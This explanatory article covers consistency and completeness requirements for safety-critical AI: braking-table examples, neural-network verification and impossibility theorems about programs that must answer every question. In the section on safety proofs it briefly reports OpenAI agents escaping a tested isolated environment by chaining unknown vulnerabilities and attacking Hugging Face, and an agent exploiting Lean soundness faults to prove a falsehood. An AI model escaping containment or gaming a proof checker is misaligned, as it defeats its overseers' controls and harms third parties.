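# Consistency and completeness as minimum requirements for safety-critical AI, and whether learned systems can meet them

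## What consistency and completeness require of a safety-critical system

A computer system is consistent if it gives equal outputs on equivalent inputs, and complete if it gives an output on every input it can receive. Engineers often treat both as minimum requirements for an autonomous system before anyone's life depends on it. The two ideas come from the specification of control software in the 1980s and 1990s, when people wrote every rule by hand. Many of today's systems, including automated cars, get part of their behaviour from machine learning, and it is much less clear how far those systems meet either requirement, or what evidence would show that they do.

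A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or do comparably serious damage. For crewed spacecraft, NASA singles out functions "which, if lost, would result in a catastrophic event". The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical autonomous machine as having sensors, decision and control logic, a communications system and actuators such as brakes. Its designers must find potential hazards, assess their risk and provide safeguards, which requires correct and complete knowledge of the system. Autonomy is not new. *The Safety of Autonomy* gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, which runs without human control but in a well-defined and partly controlled environment.

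A learned component is a newer kind of part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from explicit rules. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, illustrates the difference with Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small routine always finishes and always computes the factorial of its input. The proof was possible because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat in a photograph, which is why people use learning for that task. Albarghouthi therefore considers a proof of full correctness unrealistic there and turns to narrower properties. Consistency is attractive because an engineer can check that two photographs of one scene get the same label without defining what makes a label right.

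### The definitions

The system can be treated as a mapping from inputs and internal states to outputs. Let X be the set of inputs it can receive, S the set of its possible internal states and Y the set of its outputs. Fᵢ(x, s) is the output on the i-th run that starts in state s and receives input x. The mapping includes the state because most controllers have memory. A controller that detected a cyclist a second ago should respond to an empty camera frame differently from one that detected nothing. The index i is needed because some systems draw random numbers, so the same x and s can lead to different outputs.

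| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The identical input, in the same internal state, gets the identical output | Fᵢ(x, s) = Fⱼ(x, s) for all x, s and all runs i, j |
| Consistency | Equivalent inputs get equal outputs, or outputs that differ by no more than a stated tolerance ε | if x ≡ x′, then D(Fᵢ(x, s), Fⱼ(x′, s)) ≤ ε, for all s, i, j |
| Formal completeness | Every input gets some output | Fᵢ(x, s) exists and lies in Y, for all x, s, i |
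| Adequate completeness | Every input gets an acceptable output, including inputs nobody foresaw | Fᵢ(x, s) lies in A(x, s), for all x, s, i |

Here x ≡ x′ means that the specification requires the system to treat the two inputs alike, D measures how far apart two outputs are, and A(x, s) is the set of acceptable outputs for input x in state s. Repeatability is the weakest form of consistency, in which each input is equivalent only to itself and ε is zero. An abstention (an explicit "I don't know") counts as an output if it belongs to Y, and it may be acceptable if a safe action, such as stopping the vehicle, follows. In a real-time system, an output that misses its deadline counts as no output.

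Practitioners ask for much the same. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, respondents from both educational technology and insurance said repeatability is part of what makes a system trustworthy. Another respondent wanted a slight change in input to produce a slight change in output, and expected people to abandon a system that did something completely different the second time.

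### Three choices that come first

None of the definitions has a truth value until someone fixes the input domain, the equivalence relation and the output tolerance.

The input domain of a car's camera could be every array of pixel values that the camera can transmit, nearly all of which look like static, or only images of roads. Engineers usually narrow the domain with an operational design domain, which states the conditions (roads, weather, speeds and so on) in which a system is meant to work. From Level 3 upwards on the industry's scale of driving automation, the vehicle has to drive safely within its design domain (Becker, 2024, *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*). *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes such conditions as all the combinations of one item from each of several short lists. Three kinds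 of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes give 18 scenarios, but a realistic set of conditions gives far too many to check one by one.

Whether a system meets these requirements can depend on the domain chosen. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, imagines a text editor that has a 0.97 probability of running for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, but 0.83 when a hacker does, because the two give it different inputs. A design domain also describes the world outside the car, whereas X contains whatever reaches the sensors. If a car's design domain covers only clear weather and fog rolls in halfway through a journey, the car receives inputs from outside that domain. Adequate completeness requires an acceptable output for those inputs too, which may simply be to slow down and stop.

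The specification has to define the equivalence relation, because the raw data do not determine which inputs are equivalent. Two photographs of a street taken a moment apart can differ in almost every pixel and still require the same response, while speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 differ in a few pixels and require different responses. A mirror image may be equivalent when the question is whether a pedestrian is present, but not when the question is which side the pedestrian is on. Equivalence is also transitive (if a is equivalent to b, and b to c, then a is equivalent to c), but closeness is not, since many small steps add up to a large one. An engineer who wants to treat nearby inputs alike therefore has to specify how close the inputs must be and how much the output may differ.

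That drift is the output tolerance. It might be a tenth of a degree for a steering angle, but it is zero for a decision about whether to brake. Software engineers already use contracts for this, which Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes as commitments that the output for a given input will fall within a specified range. Sayan Mitra's research group applied the idea to perception. They first assumed a perfect picture of the surroundings, which let them guarantee safety, and then worked out how much error the real perception system introduces. Free text is harder to handle because two answers to the same medical question can agree completely while sharing hardly any words, so a useful D would have to measure meaning.

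### Where the pair comes from

Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, wrote a requirement as a two-way link between a trigger and an output. The output must occur whenever the trigger does, and only then. They also required each occurrence of a trigger to produce a single set of outputs. To test whether a specification's requirements cover every case, they joined all its trigger conditions with "or" and checked that the result was a tautology, a statement true in every possible case. For example, a specification that has a rule for input values greater than 5 needs another for values of 5 or less, and a third for when no input arrives.

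Jaffe and Leveson cared about consistency and completeness because of accidents. They describe two programs that went wrong in situations their specifications had left out. Britain installed American air traffic control software whose designers had not taken zero longitude into account, and the computer folded its map of the country in two at the Greenwich meridian. In the other case, a test pilot commanded the computer to raise the landing gear while the aircraft was standing on the runway, and it did so.

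Two years later Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, turned the approach into criteria for finding errors in specifications, based on an abstract state machine and with particular attention to robustness and lack of ambiguity. According to *Whence formulae?*, a set of University of Washington teaching slides, every state must have a transition for every possible input, including timeouts, and the conditions on the transitions must yield deterministic behaviour. Heimdahl and Leveson (1996) named these two properties completeness and consistency and worked out procedures for checking them. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, a later experience report, describes the check as deciding whether large Boolean expressions are tautologies, which a prototype tool did on a large real specification.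 The more recent *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* describes automatic checks that engineers can run on if-then tables in Simulink, a commercial engineering package, before the program is built.

Jaffe and Leveson recognized that the logical test establishes only what they called internal completeness, meaning closure with respect to what the specification already contains. Whether an autopilot should control the throttle as well as the wings is a question of external completeness, and answering it requires knowing what the autopilot is for. Becker likewise holds that completeness can only be relative, for example to the outcome of an earlier hazard analysis, while consistency simply means freedom from contradiction.

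The idea of minimum requirements for AI software goes back at least to Rushby's report for NASA, an early attempt to apply quality measures to such software. By AI software he meant heuristic, search-based programs for tasks that seemed to need human judgment. He quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who complained that rules obtained by studying people are "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". However, Rushby places the completeness and consistency of specifications among the tests for conventional software. For AI software, he discusses "desired and minimum competency requirements" instead, and evaluates competency against human experts, among other measures.

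Jaffe, Leveson and Heimdahl checked specifications for consistency and completeness, which they could do before the program existed. A trained network comes with no list of conditions and responses, so engineers have to check its behaviour instead. *Safe AI* (2022) argues that the basic assumptions of safety engineering no longer hold for AI systems, because such systems make their own judgments, and suggests that engineers might restrict what the AI part is allowed to do.

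### A braking table with a gap and a contradiction

An invented example shows both faults. Let v be a car's speed, from 0 to 40 metres per second, and d its distance from a stationary obstacle ahead, from 0 to 200 metres.

| Row | Condition as first written | Response | Condition after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v > 10 and d < 40 | brake | v ≥ 10 and d < 40 |
| 2 | v > 10 and d ≥ 40 | do not brake | v ≥ 10 and d ≥ 40 |
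| 3 | v < 10 and d < 15 | brake | v < 10 and d < 15 |
| 4 | v < 10 and d > 10 | do not brake | v < 10 and d ≥ 15 |

The four original conditions, joined with "or", reduce to "v is not 10". This is not a tautology, because it excludes a speed of exactly 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, which is ordinary in town traffic. Rows 3 and 4 contradict each other. At 8 metres per second and 12 metres from the obstacle, both conditions hold, so the table specifies both braking and not braking. If one programmer tested the rows from the top down and another from the bottom up, their cars would behave differently under the same specification.

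The repair adds the missing speed to rows 1 and 2 and raises the threshold in row 4 to 15, so every pair (v, d) now satisfies exactly one condition. Adding the missing speed to rows 3 and 4 instead, or changing row 3 rather than row 4, would also have made the conditions consistent and complete, but the repair chosen here errs towards braking.

The table also remains complete only while its domain is unchanged. If the radar returns no distance, d has no value and none of the four rows applies. Under Jaffe and Leveson's rule about absent inputs, the table needs a fifth row, perhaps "no valid reading: slow down and warn the driver".

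The repaired table is still dangerous. A car that decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, needs 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to halt from 30 metres per second. Under the table, the car can start braking as late as 40 metres from the obstacle, so it hits the obstacle at about 16 metres per second, or 58 kilometres per hour. Checking for gaps and overlaps will never reveal this error, because the table is complete and consistent even though the 40-metre threshold is wrong.

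The table is also inconsistent in the wider sense. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and a slightly noisy radar measures the same distance twice, as 39.9 metres and then as 40.1. The table is repeatable, and requirements engineers would call it consistent, but it outputs "brake" for one reading and "do not brake" for the other, even though the situation is the same.

### A neural network has no blank rows

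An ordinary neural network meets the requirement of formal completeness almost automatically. Albarghouthi models a network as a graph of arithmetic operations that computes a function from real vectors to real vectors. His smallest example computes max(0, 2x + 1), which has a value for every x. The graph has no loops, or only loops whose number of iterations depends on the length of the input, so the computation always ends. The input only has to be well-formed, with the right number of entries, each a finite number. Conventional code has to catch all other cases, such as a disconnected camera.

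The output of a network that sorts images into classes need not mean anything. Such networks commonly end in a function called softmax, which takes a score zₖ for each class k and computes exp(zₖ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are always positive and add up to one. A network whose only classes are chair, television and couch will therefore divide all the probability among those three, even if the input is a photograph of a horse or random static.

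A learned component differs most from the braking table in how hard its gaps are to find. The table's gap at 10 metres per second is visible on paper, and a tool can find it. A network trained for the same job returns a braking command at every speed, including speeds that never occurred in its training data, and those commands look like any others. One respondent in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* called a related problem "8 out of 10 correct", where most outputs are right but nobody can tell which ones are wrong. Formal completeness is therefore nearly worthless as a requirement for learned components. The main requirement has to be adequate completeness, which needs somebody to specify what is acceptable for inputs that nobody has thought of.

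### Necessary, more or less, and not sufficient

A controller that outputs "do not brake" for every input is repeatable, formally complete, and consistent under any equivalence relation and any tolerance, since its outputs never differ. It will also run people over. A controller that always brakes meets the same requirements, and it satisfies adequate completeness as well if "acceptable" means only "harmless", but it is useless because the vehicle never moves. Jaffe and Leveson saw the same problem in specifications, where as few as two requirements can form a tautology. For example, "If the value exceeds 5, open the valve; otherwise, also open the valve" covers every case by always opening the valve.

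The argument that these requirements are necessary is good but has limits. Without repeatability, a manoeuvre that went well on the test track may go differently next time under the same conditions. Without consistency, developers have to test every variant of a scene separately. An input with no acceptable output is almost by definition a hazard.

A possible objection is that a controller can be safe without being repeatable, for example if it picks at random between two equally safe ways around an obstacle. The tolerance can allow this if the specification counts the two manoeuvres as equal, but then the strictness of the requirement depends on whoever sets the tolerance.

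The requirement that a system produce an acceptable output on every input is also open to challenge. Jaffe and Leveson conceded that absolute completeness may be unnecessary and uneconomical for some applications, and asked only that engineers know the limits of a specification before deciding what to leave out. Rushby mentions that aviation regulators set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight. This is a weaker requirement, and a different kind of evidence can support a claim that a system meets it.

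### Other meanings of the two words

Both words have related senses that are easy to confuse with the ones used here. In Albarghouthi's book, consistency means agreement with basic facts about the world. A network that places object A on top of B, B on top of C and C on top of A is inconsistent in this sense, even if it gives the same answer every time.

Cheng and colleagues call training data complete when they cover all important scenarios. Because the full set of scenarios is too large, they count pairs of conditions. Their example, which uses weather, surface and road shape, has 21 possible pairs. Two well-chosen images cover 6 of them, and a third raises the count to 9. This count measures only the training data, so a network trained on all 21 pairs may still misjudge a curve in the rain.

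A verification tool is also called complete if it can always reach a verdict. Albarghouthi applies the word to methods that turn a network and a property into a system of constraints and solve it, in contrast to approximate methods. An incomplete tool may stop without an answer, as Becker notes of constraint solvers that return "unknown". A complete tool can still prove that a network is inconsistent.

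The best-known use of these terms is Kurt Gödel's. In logic, a formal theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory with a mechanically checkable list of axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic is complete. His result is about sentences and proofs, not a controller's inputs and responses, so it does not generally rule out systems that are both consistent and complete in the engineers' sense, such as the repaired braking table.

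## Theorems about programs that must answer every question

Gödel's theorem does not apply to the repaired braking table, but other theorems deal directly with programs and their answers. The oldest goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 and, in its modern form, concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops running. Turing's argument shows that no program can answer this question correctly for every program. A chatbot that accepts questions about code and always replies must therefore get some of them wrong, however it was trained.

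That limit applies to a very hard question. More surprisingly, a program that has to accept every way of describing the numbers can be bound to fail on basic arithmetic problems, even though another program gets the same problems right. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, call this the Consistent Reasoning Paradox. A small medical problem illustrates all five of its parts.

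### The dosage problem

A patient receives two chemotherapy treatments, for x₁ and x₂ seconds, at dosage rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The total dose must be 1, and the total time should be as short as possible:

minimise x₁ + x₂, subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

With a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the dose condition gives x₂ = 2 − x₁/5, so the total time is 2 + 4x₁/5. This is smallest at x₁ = 0, so the best plan skips the first treatment and gives the second for 2 seconds. In general, the best plan uses only the faster treatment. If both rates are 1/2, the total is 2 seconds however the doctor divides it, so (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are all correct.

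None of this is difficult when the rates are given as ordinary fractions. Bastounis and colleagues represent them as computer programs instead, following Turing's definition of a computable number. Such a program takes a whole number n and returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the number it describes. One program for 1/2 always returns 1/2, and another returns 0.49, 0.499 and so on, with enough nines to reach the requested precision. Two questions are equivalent if their programs describe the same rates.

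No program can then always recognise when two rates are equal. Let a₁ be exactly 1/2, let E be any program, and define a₂ by a program P that runs E for n steps on input n. P returns 1/2 if E is still running, and 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ if E stopped at step t. P validly describes a number, because the values it returns for n below t miss the final value by less than the permitted error. The two rates are equal exactly when E runs forever, so a method for recognising equal rates would solve the halting problem. Unequal rates can be recognised, because computing both to higher and higher precision will eventually show that they differ.

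Bastounis and colleagues stress that answering a question can be easier than working out which numbers it contains. For example, nobody needs to know a₁ to calculate zero times a₁. Similarly, every division of the treatment is correct in a tie, so a program can answer correctly without recognising the tie. But it has to commit to an answer after finitely many steps, and the rates may turn out to differ later.

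### Right on one wording, wrong on infinitely many

Part I of the paradox is a positive result. If each problem in a suitable collection comes in only one wording, some program answers them all correctly. Given any other wording, that program may run forever, but it never gives a wrong answer. For example, suppose only one problem in a dosage collection has equal rates. The program can compare the question with the permitted wording of that problem and return a stored answer if they match. Otherwise it computes the two rates more and more precisely until it can tell which is higher, then picks the faster treatment.

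Part II says that a program which accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong on infinitely many of them, even with unlimited memory and time. The proof uses the program itself to construct a question that it gets wrong. In a simplified version, let S be any solver. The question specifies a₁ and a₂ by programs that, on input n, simulate n steps of S working on that same question. (A standard construction allows this self-reference.) As long as S has not answered, both programs return 1/2. Suppose S answers at step t and gives the first treatment at least as much time as the second. From then on, the program for a₂ returns 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ. The second treatment is now faster, so the only correct plan uses it alone, and S is wrong by at least half a second in one of its two times, which exceeds the theorem's tolerance of 0.1. If S gives the second treatment more time, the program for a₁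 returns 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ instead. If S never answers, it fails the requirement to always answer.

Bastounis and colleagues use "consistent reasoning" to mean that the program always halts and that, if it is correct on one wording of a question, it is correct on every equivalent one. This differs from giving equal outputs on equivalent inputs. Like the controller that never brakes, a solver that returns (0, 0) for every question meets the engineers' requirements of consistency and formal completeness but is wrong. Part II therefore leaves consistency compatible with formal completeness and rules out adequate completeness for these questions if an acceptable output must be a correct plan and abstention is not allowed.

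The errors in the simplified version are also less alarming than they sound. If S ran for a thousand steps before answering (2, 0), the two rates differ by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and its plan takes almost the same time as the best one. The plan counts as wrong because the definition measures the distance between plans and ignores how little time the mistake adds. A solver that only had to come close to the right dose and the shortest time could handle every wording in this example by computing both rates to enough digits and choosing whichever looked faster. That specification would make more sense for a doctor. So even a theorem this general depends on the chosen measure of output error.

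Bastounis and colleagues also bound the length of the failing questions. For any number N, they can write down N questions on which the program fails, each of length at most

length of the program + ε + log N,

where ε is no more than 3,300 characters if the language is MATLAB. For a trillion questions the logarithm adds 12, so a solver of 10,000 characters has a trillion failing questions of at most 13,312 characters each.

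Bastounis and colleagues expect a general AI system to fail on much shorter questions than its total size suggests, because only the code that handles arithmetic counts towards the bound. This reasoning suits a conventional program with separate modules better than a neural network. A language model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and there may be no separate arithmetic part to extract. The bound would then guarantee a failure only on a question far longer than any chatbot accepts. They illustrate the problem with exchanges from 2024 in which ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude solved one dosage question and failed another, but the proof doesn't depend on these examples.

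### Checking, explaining and giving up

A second program could check the first, but by Part III, any checker that always halts will itself be wrong on infinitely many questions, even if it is given a correct answer. Suppose the solver returned (2, 0) and the supplied answer is (0, 2). Both are right if the rates are equal, but the solver is wrong if the second treatment is even slightly faster. To judge the solver, the checker would have to determine whether the rates are exactly equal.

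Random choices do not help, because if a randomised checker is right with probability above 1/2 on every question in some set, an ordinary program can be right on all of them with certainty. The program runs the checker on every possible sequence of coin flips, trying longer and longer sequences, until one verdict accounts for more than half of the total probability. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI system cannot be "almost sure" of its answers, which goes further than the theorem. The probability in the theorem comes from the checker's coin flips and has to exceed 1/2 on every question. An engineer who claims 99% reliability usually means that the system is right on 99% of the questions that come up in practice, and the theorem does not rule that out.

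Part IV is about explanation. For some family with one wording per problem, a program exists that always answers correctly, but for one of its questions the standard axioms of mathematics prove neither that the answer is correct nor that it is wrong. (The proof assumes that those axioms do not prove false statements of a certain simple kind.)

Part V shows that a program allowed to abstain can take a question and a time limit and, within that limit, return either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". For the dosage problem, the program computes both rates more and more precisely until it can tell them apart or time runs out. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, a precision of n = 4 is always enough. Each computed value is then within 1/16 of the true rate, so the two values differ by at least 0.275, and errors could account for at most 0.125 of that. If the rates differed by a billionth,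 the program might need n = 32. If they are equal, it returns "I don't know" whatever the time limit.

Bastounis and colleagues associate an "I don't know" function with any such program. The function is 1 for questions the program answers given enough time, and 0 for those it never answers. In the dosage problem, a program can confirm a 1 by finding a difference between the rates, but no amount of computing can confirm a 0. Logicians call sets with this one-sided property Σ₁. As a result, no program without a time limit can answer every untied question and abstain on exactly the tied ones, so the limit is unavoidable. A program that reaches it has to abstain without determining whether more time would have produced an answer.

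This makes the program trustworthy again, in the sense that it is never wrong, but not strictly consistent. Under the same time limit, it may answer one wording of a question and abstain on an equivalent wording whose numbers take longer to compute. Bastounis and colleagues' definition permits this. An engineer who requires equal outputs would have to decide whether a braking command and "I don't know" count as equal. For a moving car, they probably should not.

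Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, accepts the theorem but argues that current language models do not strictly belong to the formal class it describes, since nobody has shown that they reason consistently in the theorem's sense. He also separates the theorem's "I don't know" function from practical devices such as a confidence threshold, below which a model declines to answer. How well those devices work is an empirical question. Both papers are preprints, Bastounis and colleagues' from August 2024 and Ravikumar's from September 2026.

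### What an accurate system has to leave unanswered

A program that is allowed to abstain can avoid every error by abstaining all the time. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, ask what such a program must leave unanswered if it is never to be wrong. They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain on any question.
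- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate. Their reasons may be proofs, tests or anything else.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

One theorem is that no accurate and trusted system can reason at human level. The main example is a reviewer A, which reads a program and outputs "well-behaved" if the program always stops, "not well-behaved" if it does not, or "don't know".

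Panigrahy and Sharan describe a short program, here called G, about which the reviewer, A, cannot give the right answer. G runs A on G's own text. If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever. If A outputs anything else, G returns 0 and stops. An accurate A cannot output "well-behaved", because G would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So A outputs something else, and G stops at once, which makes it well-behaved. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore work out that G is well-behaved, but A can never output that answer.

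The sketch assumes that A always stops and makes no random choices. The full proof needs neither assumption, because G receives a record of A's steps as an extra input and checks it. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, and to reviewers that look for "harmful" states instead of endless loops, as long as the reviewer always stops and does not enter such states itself. They also show that if A always stops and only has to state probabilities that are right to within 0.25, there is still a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which A always abstains.

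The step from accuracy to trust is the most debatable part. The human proof that G stops assumes that A is accurate, and people may have only test results to support that assumption. A sceptic could say they have proved only that G stops if A is accurate. Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of trust, people can assume this accuracy. The result also does not show that people have an ability that machines lack, because a second reviewer that assumed A was accurate could solve G as well. Panigrahy and Sharan make a similar point about improved versions of A, which can learn to handle the old G but each have a new G of their own.

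Panigrahy and Sharan accept that the failures are worst cases, and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. They also accept that human reasoning is error-prone, and claim only that people who trust an accurate system can solve some problems that it cannot. A version of the paper appears in the proceedings of FORC 2026, a computer science conference, and its acknowledgements thank anonymous reviewers, so it has been through peer review.

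### No general test for safety, but proofs for particular programs

The limit on the reviewer that looks for harmful states is a special case of an older one. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, a preprint by Kang and Kim (2026), defines a program as unsafe if some input makes it violate its specification after some number of steps. One such input is enough to prove the program unsafe. A program is safe if no input ever does this, which is a claim about infinitely many runs.

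No procedure sorts all programs correctly into safe and unsafe. Given a program Q known to be unsafe and any program E, we can build a new program that simulates E and then, if E stops, runs Q. If the simulation does no harm and does not prevent Q's harm, the new program is unsafe exactly when E stops. A perfect safety test would therefore solve the halting problem.

This limit also applies to clever searches for faults. Kang and Kim consider any computable method of proposing test inputs, including a trained model, together with any computable rule for when to stop looking. Any violation the search reports is real, but it will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. Their practical example is the isolated environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 before attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment,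 but the agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities.

An engineer can still prove that a particular program is safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out a violation of the specification. For example, a speed limiter might store a target speed v as a whole number, starting at 0. At each step it reads a request from the driver. It adds 1 if the request is to go faster and v is below 30, subtracts 1 if the request is to go slower and v is above 0, and otherwise leaves v alone. The specification is that v never exceeds 30, and the invariant is that v lies between 0 and 30. This holds at the start, and every step preserves it because v rises only when it is below 30 and falls only when it is above 0. The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, of any length, without examining them individually.

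An engineer may fail to find an invariant, and some safe programs have no proof in a given system of axioms. Even a successful proof rests on conditions that it does not establish. Kang and Kim list four: the proof checker must accept only valid proofs, the axioms must be consistent, the formal specification must express what people mean by safety, and the model of the program must match the system in use. The speed limiter's proof does not cover a car that rolls downhill faster than its target speed. Proof checkers also have faults. Version 4.34.0 of Lean, a widely used checker, repaired three soundness faults, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a falsehood in two separate ways.

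### Comparisons with Gödel

People often describe results like these as Gödel's theorem applied to AI. That description fits Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, which they present as a restatement of Gödel's. They use a program that refers to a reviewer's verdict on itself in place of Gödel's sentence that refers to its own unprovability. They distinguish their proof from a more famous argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that people have insights no machine can have because people can see the truth of sentences that a machine cannot prove. The standard reply to Lucas and Penrose is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan's claim applies only to accurate machines that people trust.

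The Consistent Reasoning Paradox is less closely related to Gödel's theorem. Only Part IV concerns what the axioms leave unproved, and Bastounis and colleagues say that it resembles Gödel's theorem but is mathematically different. Part II concerns wrong answers. An incomplete formal theory neither proves nor refutes some sentence, whereas a program that has to answer gives a wrong answer instead. A network that labels camera images has neither axioms nor proofs, so calling its mistakes "Gödelian" is at best a figure of speech.

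### How far the theorems reach

The halting problem and the Consistent Reasoning Paradox both require infinitely many possible inputs, but a car's controller has only finitely many. For example, a camera with a million grey pixels, each with 256 levels, can produce about 10 to the power of 2.4 million different images. In principle, a table could list an acceptable response to each image, with the same response for all equivalent images, as long as such responses exist. Adding a finite memory would only make the table longer. A controller that used this table would be repeatable, consistent and adequately complete, so these two theorems do not show that a safe braking controller is impossible.

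Bastounis and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection and reply that a general AI system cannot limit the length of its input. They argue that a person shown a string such as 00…01 in a window with a scrollbar can find the last digit however long the string is, and that a machine meant to match people must do the same. This may hold for a machine meant to pass every version of Turing's imitation game, but nobody requires a braking controller to handle inputs of unlimited length.

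They add that, even in a finite universe, whoever has room to store the program also has room to write down questions that defeat it. The lookup table is not a counterexample. A table that answers every question of up to 1,000 characters is itself vastly longer than 1,000 characters, so the questions guaranteed to defeat it are too long to be in it.

A finite set of inputs does not always help, however. If the reviewer A runs as a service that other programs can call, G takes only a few lines to write and could easily turn up among the programs A has to review. No table can contain a correct yes or no for G, because the entry "well-behaved" makes G loop forever and the entry "not well-behaved" makes it stop, so the only correct entry is "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan call the relevance of such self-reference somewhat speculative, but suggest it may be plausible in systems with general-purpose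 abilities.

A related theorem adds a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, yet an accurate reviewer that runs for less than about T steps must abstain on it. The theorem limits how fast the reviewer can work, even on questions that a computer could settle by running the program for T steps.

The table doesn't help an engineer, because nobody could build it and its existence gives no reason to think that training will produce a network that behaves like it. Kang and Kim make a corresponding point about safety checks. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle somebody could examine them all. But 300 bits already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real machines have billions of bits. For a controller, the question is therefore whether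 somebody can prove something about the particular program or network, or gather enough evidence about how it behaves.

The theorems are most relevant to systems that accept open-ended language or code, such as an assistant that answers dosage questions in free text or an agent that approves other programs before they run. These systems can receive long and varied inputs, including some that an adversary has built around the system's own code. If the permitted inputs are broad enough, no program can give a definite and correct answer to all of them, so the specification has to allow the system to abstain and define what happens when it does.

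## Yes-or-no decisions on continuous measurements

A simpler limit applies even to controllers with finitely many inputs whenever the specification requires almost identical inputs to get the same decision. It applies to neural networks, hand-written tables and human drivers.

### A thousand small steps

Suppose a controller f receives a distance d between 0 and 100 metres and returns either "brake" or "do not brake". The sensor may be wrong by up to ε = 0.1 metres, so the specification requires f(d) = f(d′) whenever d and d′ differ by at most ε.

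The controller has to brake at 0 metres. Since 0.1 metres is within the tolerance, it also has to brake there, therefore at 0.2 metres, and after 1,000 steps at 100 metres. Only a controller that always brakes or one that never brakes meets the requirement. Any controller that brakes at 0 metres but not at 100 violates the requirement somewhere, and a tester can find where in ten tests. The first test is at 50 metres, and each further test halves the interval in which the decision changes, until it is a single step of 0.1 metres.

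This argument holds regardless of how f works. A tolerance of a millimetre only lengthens the chain to 100,000 steps. Likewise, if somebody gradually blends a picture labelled "pedestrian" into one labelled "empty road", the label has to change between two pictures that look identical.

The argument requires an input domain without gaps wider than ε. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) states in topological terms that a classifier with discrete outputs can be stable only if its input space is disconnected. A machine that sorts nuts from bolts might have such a space, since nothing on the conveyor belt is halfway between the two. But a car approaching an obstacle passes through every intermediate distance, so the distances it must classify have no such gap.

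### An undecided band

The usual fix is to put an undecided range between the two decisions. For example, the controller could brake below 40 metres, return "undecided" from 40 to 40.1 metres, and not brake beyond that. Two distances within 0.1 metres of each other then never get opposite decisions.

But the car has to do something while the controller is undecided. If it brakes, the boundary moves to 40.1 metres, and if it carries on, the boundary is at 40. A third action, such as light braking, creates two boundaries. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) describes a driver who stops at a railway crossing whenever he cannot decide if it is safe to cross. He still has to decide whether he can decide, so the rule "merely pushes the decision back one level".

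The boundary disappears only if the action changes gradually across the band. For example, the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared at distances up to 40 metres, then progressively less, with no braking from 60 metres. An error of 0.1 metres then changes the deceleration by 0.04, which no passenger would notice. An error of ε changes it by 8ε/w, where w is the width of the band in metres. If the band is only 0.1 metres wide, the same 0.1-metre error can switch the braking between full and none, just as it could with a threshold. If the output has to cover a range of 8 over the chain's 1,000 steps, at least one step must change it by 0.008 or more.

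Grading also has drawbacks. The car now brakes lightly for obstacles at 55 metres that may need no response yet, and every intermediate output has to be safe. Lamport imagines a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road. He can safely pass it on either side, but he hits it if he steers a middle course. He can grade his speed instead, slowing more the closer his path comes to the tree and stopping if necessary. He may stay stopped for some time, but he will not crash. Aircraft cannot stop, and Lamport proves that some starting positions lead to a collision even though pilots can turn, climb and dive by any amount.

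### When either decision is acceptable

When a traffic light turns yellow, the worst outcome is for a car to stop halfway through the intersection. *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (2018) proves that no continuous rule for choosing an autonomous car's acceleration can handle the light safely from every starting position and speed. These starting states form a connected space, so a continuous rule that never stopped a car halfway would have to stop every car before the intersection or send every car through.

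The solution is to write two overlapping cases and let the program choose either one where both apply. Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second, the light stays yellow for 3 seconds, and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car can stop in time if it is at least 22.5 metres from the junction, and it can reach the junction before the light turns red if it is at most 45 metres away (ignoring the width of the junction). Between those distances both decisions are safe, so two nearly identical cars may behave differently without either being wrong.

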